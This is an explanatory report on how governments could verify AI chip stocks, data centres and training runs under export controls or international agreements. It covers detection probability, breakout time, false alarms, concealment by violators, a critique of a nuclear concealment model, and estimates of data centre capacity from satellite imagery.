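# Verifying AI chips, data centres and training runs when monitoring conditions change

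## What is monitored, and by what means

Compute verification is the practice of checking how many AI chips a state or company has, where the chips are, and what they compute. Governments already do part of this when they enforce export controls on chips, and researchers have proposed a fuller version for international agreements that would set limits or conditions on AI development. In both cases, a verifier tries to gather enough evidence to judge whether the monitored party, whose chips or data centres it checks, is keeping a rule. Monitoring is the gathering of this evidence. How much the verifier can see depends on the monitoring conditions, which are its sensors, the records it can read, the access it has and the technology it watches. These conditions change over time.

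### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs very many simple arithmetic operations at once, which is most of the work in training or running a modern AI model. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the standard reference point. A data centre is the building or campus that houses such chips and their power supply, cooling and cabling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the data centre from the cluster, which is the computing equipment inside. One data centre can host several clusters, and a single owner's cluster can spread over many sites, so the number of buildings can differ from the number of clusters.

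A training run is the computation that produces a model. The chips process data and adjust the model's internal numbers, usually for weeks or months. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the chips perform. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training runs of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP.

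Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit is a little crude because it leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has about the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, but its larger memory makes it better at some jobs.

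An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or a little over three months on 3,000 chips. That is close to what Baker and colleagues mean by "large-scale" use, which is thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They add that the largest developers were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so a verifier could set its threshold much higher and leave more of the industry unmonitored. Their scheme mostly excludes smaller uses. They see this as a protection against government overreach, but also as a gap, since a powerful model might do harm without running at scale.

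### Why verifiers count chips

A training run also needs electricity, data and code, and a verifier could in principle try to account for any of these. Baker and colleagues choose chips largely by ruling out the others. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would mean examining the whole economy. Data and code take up so little space that their owner can hide them easily. Chips are more specialised than electricity and harder to hide than data or code, since a large run needs thousands of them in working order.

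Few firms can make AI chips. Wasil and colleagues point to ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which manufacturers need to make the latest generation of chips. An inspector who finds these machines in a factory knows roughly what kind of chip it can produce, and can use the number of machines or the floor area to put an upper bound on its output.

The approach becomes less effective over time because the same violation gets easier as factories make more chips each year, the chips get faster, and developers find training methods that need fewer operations. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold indefinitely. They think governments can use verification to monitor the most advanced systems, understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

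### Two questions for any regime

In Baker and colleagues' scheme, companies and cloud providers first confidentially declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. The verifier then checks whether the declared uses are as described and comply with the rules, and whether there are large undeclared uses.

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips and states that they run an approved chatbot. It could be breaking the rules in four ways:

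- The chips are really training a new model, so the declaration is false.
- The chips do run the chatbot, but the chatbot never passed a test that the rules require.
- Some of the 10,000 chips spend part of their time on work missing from the declaration.
- The company has another 5,000 chips in a building that it never declared.

The first two cases belong to the question about declared uses and the last two to the question about undeclared ones. Undeclared compute means compute of the last kind and any other chips that a party has or uses without reporting them. A violator needs only one of the four routes and will presumably take the one the verifier checks least well, so Baker and colleagues treat the whole regime as only as strong as the weakest of the four checks. They allow for an exception in which someone splits a violation into pieces that are each too small to notice.

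Some of these questions also require much more sensitive information than others. To check a declared use, the verifier needs some way to test the models, data and code themselves, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. A list of data centres is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The difficulty with undeclared compute is showing that none exists anywhere in a large country.

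### Three families of method

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose cooperation the verifier needs.

| Family | Cooperation needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | None from the suspected state | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Access-dependent methods | Permission from the suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
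| Hardware-dependent methods | Agreement with the major chip manufacturers | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting |

National technical means is an old arms-control term for what a state can find out on its own, for example by detecting a data centre's waste heat in infrared satellite images. Whistleblowers fit this category less well, because a determined government can stop employees from reaching the verifier. Wasil and colleagues concede this and suggest regular in-person interviews, which would in practice need access.

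Inspecting a data centre is the most straightforward method that depends on access. Inspectors read the unique identifiers on the chips, compare them with the declared inventory and look for signs of tampering. The model comes from nuclear arms control, where the New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, each with a narrow list of things to count or confirm.

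Hardware-dependent methods rely on evidence from the chip itself, such as an alert sent when someone links together more chips than the rules allow. The nearest precedent is a line of graphics chips Nvidia once sold, whose firmware and drivers detected whether the owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Adapting the idea to AI training would take further research, and the method would not cover the advanced chips already in circulation that lack such features.

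Wasil and colleagues call national technical means a valuable starting point, while Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement and base their regime on chip features, devices attached to chips, and people. Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to get around the technical parts of their regime until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. A verifier starting now would therefore rely mostly on methods whose effectiveness is uncertain.

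### Export control and agreements between rivals

These methods apply in two different settings. Under export control, one state writes the rules, grants the licences and punishes violations, chiefly by cutting off supply. It does not need the consent of the country it is restricting. But it has to act through sellers and data centre operators, and its authority stops at its border, so American officials need Chinese permission to inspect a data centre in China.

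The working example is US export controls on advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, extended them to remote access, meaning the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. BIS (2026) says this is meant to stop customers from getting around the limits on shipments by renting computing power in third countries.

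According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of rated chip speed, to a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites the news site TechCrunch. On the assumptions used earlier, 750 H100s would take nearly thirteen months to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold is well below the scale of a leading developer.

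In an agreement between rivals, each side both monitors and is monitored. Each has to negotiate for access and wants to show that it is complying without revealing its models. The sides could check each other, as Washington and Moscow did, or a third party could do it, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for civilian nuclear material.

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and Beijing confirmed it the next day as an AI dialogue. The official wording in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provides for a channel to communicate about AI incidents and an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share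 practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported a more general remark by Xi, who called for AI to remain under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

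None of these reported terms limits chips or training runs, or gives either side a right to inspect anything. As of late November 2026, the United States and China have no publicly known agreement that verifies compute. The specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* don't expect one soon. They foresee a system of incident notices rather than comprehensive governance. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, says that even for this, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

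### How monitoring conditions change

A verifier can lose the ability to detect a violation because a sensor degrades, the thing it monitors changes, or someone withdraws the verifier's permission to monitor.

The infrared satellite can become less effective at detecting secret data centres even when it is working properly. Wasil and colleagues point out that the owner of such a data centre could pump its heat into a large body of water. The chips would run as before, but the satellite image would show much less heat.

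When companies rent chips instead of importing them, what needs monitoring changes. Customs records track chips across borders, but a Chinese company that rents chips abroad brings none into China. BIS had earlier advised that its export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas rental would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If that forecast was right, a perfect record of every chip entering China, including smuggled ones, would have missed nearly a third of the country's advanced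 compute.

Inspections are the monitoring method most at risk when a government withdraws permission. A government that lets inspectors check chip identifiers this year can turn them away next year, even if neither the chips nor the inspectors' instruments have changed.

Some of these losses are harder for the verifier to notice than others. A refused inspection is obvious immediately, but hidden cooling can make a working data centre look like an empty site, and customs records look no different when companies switch from buying chips to renting them. The remedies also differ, since another sensor may find the hidden site but the rental problem required a new rule.

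Monitoring conditions can also improve. Under the November rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate who ultimately owns or controls their customers, and the law presumes that a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre will not provide this information. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if regular reports are filed. Katten describes these reports as monthly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter or other transferor files them. Malaysia's trade minister has said separately that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

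These records may give American officials a better view of rented chips in Southeast Asia, but how much better will depend on enforcement, which has barely begun. The rule may also make Beijing less willing to discuss inspections in China. It took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures.

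## How likely a violation is to be detected, and how soon

The detection probability of a monitoring method is the chance that it reveals a particular violation within a stated period. The number means little unless both the violation and the period are specified. A satellite might have a good chance of finding a campus with 100,000 chips but almost no chance of finding 1,000 chips in a basement. An 80 per cent chance of detection over ten years is much weaker than the same chance over one year.

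The period that matters for detection depends on the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, from the first forbidden step, to obtain what the rule is meant to deny them. If inspectors discover a secret training run a month after it ends, the violator already has the model. A regime has to detect violations early enough to respond before breakout.

### Working out the breakout time

As an illustration, suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and a government has secretly gathered 100,000 H100e. At 40 per cent of rated peak speed, each H100e performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the whole stock performs 4 × 10^19. The run then takes

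10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 H100e the same run would take nine and a half months, and with a million it would take three days.

The government also needs a facility to house the chips. Construction times vary, but if construction took 12 months, for illustration, the breakout time would be about 13 months, and the verifier would have that long to detect a violation.

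A violator that already has a data centre can skip construction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises this problem for agreements that check how parties use their chips but have no hardware to block forbidden uses. The parties keep large amounts of computing power, which they could redirect to forbidden training at once. If a government misuses its own declared data centre, the breakout time is the 29 days of the training run.

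*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also accounts for the time needed to respond. It models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. So the detection delay plus the response delay has to be shorter than the catch-up time, unless the agreed pause is due to end sooner.

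The response delay can make a big difference. Suppose, again for illustration, that monitoring has an 80 per cent chance of revealing a violation within a year, spread evenly over the year, and that governments need three months to respond. For the hidden site, an alarm is useful only in the first ten of the 13 months, and the chance of getting one by then is about 74 per cent. For the run in the declared data centre, the chance of an alarm during the 29 days is about 12 per cent, and even an alarm on the first day would come too late for a three-month response.

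Annual inspections, however thorough, would do little to stop the 29-day run, because the violator could start the day after the inspectors leave and finish eleven months before they return. Declared data centres need something closer to continuous monitoring, or a response that governments have agreed on in advance and can carry out within days.

Breakout time also depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. But if the leader waits out the full 36-month pause and then restarts, it still reaches the most advanced level in the model first, in month 39.6. The breakout time is therefore 12 months if a temporary lead is enough to do the damage, but if the damage comes only from reaching that level first, the follower never breaks out. Negotiators would have to settle which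 outcome the rule should prevent before they could say how fast detection needs to be.

### How much detection is enough

A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably get away with it, because it would lose the benefits of the agreement if caught. In Gan's example, each country's payoff is 2.5 for a working agreement, 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side never answers, and 1.0 for an open race, which is what follows if a country is caught cheating. If the chance of being caught in time is p, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p, so cheating is no better than complying once p reaches about 32 per cent.

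With a 12-month window, monitoring could take 31 months on average to reveal a violation and still deter it. But monitoring this slow gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, which would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Better monitoring costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than it gains from the agreement. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the best monitoring they would pay for at the start of the pause has about a 49 per cent chance of detecting a violation.

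Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence on which to base some of the values behind them, so a negotiator could not use 32 per cent as a target. The example also assumes that there are no false alarms.

### False alarms

Verifiers can usually catch more violations by reacting to weaker signals, but they also get more false alarms, where nobody has broken the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW), and there are probably more now. If a method raised false alarms at a hypothetical 5 per cent of 500 sites each year, the verifier would have 25 false alarms to investigate, more than New START's 18 inspections a year could cover.

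A true alarm is less convincing when many of a method's alarms are false. If 100 of the 1,000 governments that had signed an agreement were secretly violating it, a method with an 80 per cent detection probability and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 80 violators and 45 of the 900 compliant governments, so 64 per cent of its alarms would be right. With a detection probability of 20 per cent, it would flag 20 violators and the same 45 compliant governments, so more than two-thirds of its alarms would be wrong.

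Few governments would abandon an agreement on evidence like that. A verifier can do better by using a cheap method to find suspicious sites and a more intrusive one to check them. For example, Baker and colleagues think open-source intelligence (news reports, social media posts and other public information) could reveal hidden construction, especially if inspectors can then visit the suspect site. But the visit takes time to arrange, and the violator keeps working in the meantime.

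### When detection gets harder every year

Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden site runs for five years and the verifier has a 30 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance of missing it every year is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of finding it is about 83 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 30 per cent but falls by a quarter each year, as the owner gets better at hiding the site or the technology changes, the chance of finding it within the five years is about 64 per cent.

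| Year | Constant yearly chance | Found by the end of the year | Falling yearly chance | Found by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% | 22.5% | 46% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 16.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 12.7% | 61% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% | 9.5% | 64% |

If the yearly chance of detection stays constant, the verifier will almost certainly find the site eventually, but with the falling chance, the total never exceeds about 73 per cent, even if the site runs forever. A violator also gains by waiting, since one that starts in year five has a less than 10 per cent chance of being detected in its first year. Upgrades help if they come early enough. For example, restoring the yearly chance to 30 per cent at the start of year three, then letting it fall again, would raise the five-year total from 64 to about 76 per cent.

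The chance of detection may fall, partly because chips are becoming more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW and that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that pace continued for five years, new chips could supply the same computing power with about 12 MW, an unremarkable size for a data centre. Better training methods may also reduce the computing power a violator needs.

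The chance of detection can also change over the life of a single site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares underwater data centres with ones underground or in ordinary industrial buildings. Building an underwater site requires a conspicuous marine operation, but once the site is running, heat sensors are unlikely to find it except in very shallow or calm water. An industrial building attracts little attention during construction because deliveries and staff look normal. It may be easier to find afterwards.

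These two patterns give the verifier very different amounts of time to respond before breakout. In the earlier example, the chips run for only the last 29 days of a 13-month breakout. The verifier therefore has months to respond if it detects the site during construction, but less than a month if the site becomes visible only when it starts running. Detection at that stage is still useful if the owner goes on to train more models there.

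Breakout time can shrink as well. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power to cheat with. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries' AI systems stays the same. A verifier that takes ten months to detect a violation is fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, even if its methods remain just as effective.

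### What silence is worth

Most years of monitoring will probably find no violations, and the verifier has to decide how much that should reassure it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 imaginary governments are violating the agreement. Ignoring false alarms, if the detection probability is 80 per cent over a year, the verifier catches 80 violators and misses 20, so 20 of the 920 governments with a clean record, or 2.2 per cent, are cheating. If the detection probability is 20 per cent, it misses 80, and 8.2 per cent of the governments with a clean record are cheating.

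If the verifier starts by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a particular government is committing a violation, a year with no detections should lower its estimate to 2.2 per cent with the better method and 8.2 per cent with the worse one. The year looks the same in both cases. If the verifier has the worse method but thinks it has the better one, its estimate will be just over a quarter of what it should be.

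When detection is getting harder, it's easy to take too much reassurance from years in which nothing is detected. If monitors have a constant 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation each year, five years without a detection should reduce a 10 per cent suspicion to 1.8 per cent. If that chance starts at 30 per cent but falls by a quarter each year, the suspicion should fall only to 3.8 per cent. Both figures assume that a violator would have been cheating for all five years. If a violation began last month, the earlier years without a detection are no evidence about it.

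Finding no violations at one kind of site can also tell inspectors almost nothing about another kind. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, report that international nuclear inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme until 1991. Monitoring at the time concentrated on declared facilities, and much of Iraq's work was at undeclared ones.

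The wider nuclear record is better than this case suggests. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the verification systems for the INF Treaty, START and New START, which limited American and Soviet or Russian weapons, have had no known major failures. The system for checking that other countries were not developing nuclear weapons repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s. Even so, other states discovered the weapon programmes behind those facilities, or the countries running the programmes abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. A 13-month breakout would leave much less time for either to happen after the first detection method had failed.

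For AI, too, the hard part is detecting undeclared sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, says that giving the parties justified confidence that nobody is running a secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, but that monitoring could not rule out such a site with full confidence.

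*How to Catch a GPU* also gives a rough upper limit on how many chips could be missing. It traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the paper, much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is useful but very high, because a million missing chips could complete the forbidden run in three days if they were all as fast as an H100 and all in one place.

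### Combining methods

A verifier can make up for weak methods by using several at once. Suppose three methods each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site in a year, and they fail independently of one another. The chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it within the year is 87.5 per cent.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the methods are independent. A common-cause failure, in which one event disables several methods at once, breaks that assumption. For example, if a government expels foreign inspectors, takes down their cameras and cuts off their data feeds on the same day, the verifier loses all three methods. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such an event during the year. The three methods then have an 87.5 per cent chance of finding the site only in the other 80 per cent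 of cases, so the overall chance of detection falls to 70 per cent.

Adding more methods that the same event could disable helps little. A fourth such method, with a 50 per cent chance of finding the site, raises the total to 75 per cent, and no number of further ones could raise it above 80 per cent. Adding a method with only a 30 per cent chance would instead raise the total to 79 per cent if that method still worked after the event. When one event threatens most of a regime, it can be better to spend money on a mediocre method that would keep working than on a good one that the event could disable. The regime's designers need to work out which AI monitoring methods could fail from the same cause.

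The methods also have to cover the same violation. Three good ways of checking what a declared data centre is computing give no chance of finding an undeclared one. Some methods can detect more kinds of violation than others. For example, Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could work even if a violator split its AI development across relatively small clusters, which inspections might miss.

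### A nuclear model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog have built a model of what happens when technology makes violations easier to hide while detection also improves. Their subject is nuclear weapons. They worry that AI, 3D printing and simulation software will help states to build a bomb in secret, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies will adopt new tools too slowly to keep up. They describe the model as a way to organise the problem and not as a forecast. It has six steps:

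1. A concealment index measures how well technology helps a state to evade detection. It starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. In the "Limited AI" scenario it initially doubles about every three years, in "Disruptive AI" about every two years, and in "Transformative AI" about every seven months.
2. A detection index starts at 50 and rises in jumps, by 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. Allison and Herzog use jumps because governments have usually improved monitoring after a crisis, as they did after the discovery of Iraq's programme.
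3. The gap is the concealment index minus the detection index. It starts at −30, which favours the detectors.
4. The gap determines the chance that the world detects a secret programme, through the formula 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)). This is a logistic curve, which starts near 100 per cent, drops steeply around a gap of zero and levels off at 10 per cent. The 10 per cent floor stands for the chance that somebody finds out, however good the concealment is.
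5. States attempt a secret breakout at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. In some versions the rate increases as the gap approaches and passes a threshold of 40, and it can reach four times the original rate. This represents states that try because they expect to get away with it.
6. Multiplying the rate of attempts by the chance of evading detection, and adding up the result over ten years, gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

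Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot" programme of investment in detection. It adds 12 points to the detection index in year one and 10 points in each of years three and six, and makes the curve steeper. The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| Scenario | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, rate of attempts can rise | Moonshot, rate of attempts can rise |
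|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

If the expected number of undetected attempts in the decade is 0.17, the chance of at least one is 16 per cent; if it is 1.44, the chance is 76 per cent. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection can contain the risk if concealment improves at a moderate pace. If concealment improves as fast as in the Transformative AI scenario, they think governments would get more from controlling the technology itself or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

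### Testing the model

The results depend almost entirely on when the concealment index overtakes the detection index, because the chance of detection falls from 98 per cent when the detection index is 10 points ahead to 12 per cent when it is 10 points behind. With ordinary upgrades, concealment overtakes detection after 6.3 years in the Limited AI scenario, 4.4 years in Disruptive AI and 1.1 years in Transformative AI. Multiplying the years then left in the decade by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 per cent chance of evasion gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 expected undetected attempts, almost the same as the full model.

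This also explains the moonshot results. Under Transformative AI, the moonshot delays the switch by only about four months. Under Limited AI, it delays the switch from year 6.3 to year 10.3, so the risk appears to vanish partly because Allison and Herzog chose a ten-year horizon.

When the rate of attempts can rise, the moonshot cuts the Transformative AI figure from 1.44 to 0.90, mainly because it narrows the gap. In the model, fewer states attempt a violation when the gap is smaller. Better detection contributes little, because the chance of detection is near the 10 per cent floor for most of the decade with or without the moonshot. It is an assumption that real governments would respond to the gap in this way.

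The date of the switch depends in turn on index values that Allison and Herzog chose. They started the indices at 20 and 50 to reflect a consensus that detectors are ahead today. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a point on the scale doesn't correspond to anything real. If the detection index started at 60 instead of 50, the Limited AI figure would fall from 0.17 to about 0.08.

The starting gap of −30 also fits badly with the evidence they cite. They say they chose the slope of the curve to match the roughly 90 per cent detection probability that nuclear inspectors aim for, but at that gap the formula gives nearly 100 per cent. It gives 90 per cent only after the detectors' lead has shrunk to about 5 points. Nearly perfect detection is also hard to reconcile with the undeclared facilities that inspectors missed.

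Allison and Herzog say that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the Transformative AI scenarios. But their formula gives a reduction of about 6 per cent, because a violator's chance of evasion would fall only from 90 to 85 per cent. An early version of the detection formula in the article also has the wrong sign, so that better concealment would make detection easier. The published results fit the later version, which is the one given above.

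There is some evidence for the rate of attempts, but it is thin. Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically capable states each have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in a given year, which gives about 0.05 new programmes a year. As a check, they count four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024. Two of these began before 1991, and the other two give a similar rate of about 0.06 a year. This count includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate is higher if others stayed secret, and those are the most important cases in a model of undetected attempts.

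The model's biggest limitation for AI verification is that it has no breakout time. Each attempt has a single probability of detection, which depends on the gap at that moment. The model treats a programme discovered in its first month the same as one discovered the day before it produces a weapon. It also doesn't specify what period the 10 per cent floor covers. If 10 per cent were a yearly chance, a programme that lasted five years would face a 41 per cent chance of discovery, and the floor would be a much stronger protection than it is in the model.

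The difference in pace between concealment and monitoring does seem to carry over to AI compute. Chips become more efficient every year, which helps violators even though nobody intends it, while monitoring tends to improve in jumps. For example, the American rule on remote access brought rented chips under the controls all at once. Allison and Herzog find that when concealment improves quickly, bringing a monitoring upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size. This follows from the steepness of the curve and doesn't depend much on their particular numbers. It would apply to AI if detection also collapses once concealment gets far enough ahead, but nobody has shown that it does.

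The nuclear model's risk figures can't be applied to AI agreements, because its rate of attempts comes from the history of nuclear programmes and AI agreements have no such history. A state that wants a bomb has to produce or obtain fissile material, which has few civilian uses, whereas a state that wants to break an AI agreement may already own the chips and use them for legitimate work. An AI version of the model would need a separate detection probability for each method, size of site and stage of construction, as well as the time each violation takes. Public sources offer only rough estimates of these for most methods.

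## Seeing data centres from outside

Satellite imagery has the best public record of these methods, because independent analysts have used it on many of the largest AI data centres and published their working. The main public source is the Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. It opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 coverage had reached about 46 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Much of the remainder is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden.

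### From an image to a number of chips

An analyst first has to find the site, usually without satellite images. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

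Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans. Epoch AI has a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts these features into a cooling capacity. The next step is

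IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips follows from

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment).

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, shows how this works. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each of the eight buildings at 103 megawatts (MW). The Nvidia B200 chips in the first building use up to about 1,200 watts each, and including other equipment raises this by a factor of about 1.74, to roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip. Dividing 103 MW by 2.1 kilowatts gives about 49,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 50,000. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, which makes about 127,000 H100e for the building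 and just over a million for the site.

Analysts then compare the result with other evidence. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents list how many there are and how powerful they are. For Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of one building's total power, drawn from company statements and its own models of cooling and chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The 103 MW figure for IT power matches one that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported. Abilene is therefore a good site for testing the method against disclosed figures, but its published estimate uses other evidence as well as images.

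### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure, and it estimates that 80 per cent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it had adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors, so the 77 to 118 per cent range partly measures how well the model fits the data used to adjust it.

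Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and estimated one building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size.

Even a good estimate of cooling capacity can leave a data centre's IT power uncertain. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each building at the site and doesn't explain the difference. Spare cooling capacity may account for some of it.

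The type of chip matters even more. In its figures for Omaha, Epoch AI assumes the same power in every building but newer Google chips in the later ones.

| Omaha building | Operating from | IT power | Computing power added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e |
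| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e |

Suppose an analyst estimated 79 MW for an unknown building, could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, and couldn't tell which of the chip types used in the first three Omaha buildings it contained. Its computing power could be from about 29,000 to 155,000 H100e. Epoch AI narrows such ranges by working out which chips the owner has recently bought. That works for Google or Microsoft, but the owner of a secret site may be unknown.

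### Telling whether a site is running

A building can look finished months before its chips are working. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in an image from 24 March 2026. Epoch AI doubted that they were fully operational, partly because fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. In April, Oracle said that 200 MW was operating, which matched the capacity of two buildings. Epoch AI now puts the start of Buildings 3 and 4 in late May.

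The latest Abilene image in the database dates from late July, when the last four buildings had roofs but no confirmed activity. In September, Oracle told investors that six buildings had been delivered. Epoch AI estimates that the final two started operating in November, because an earlier building took seven months to go from a similar stage to operation. About a quarter of the million H100e it lists for the site is therefore inferred from construction times rather than observed.

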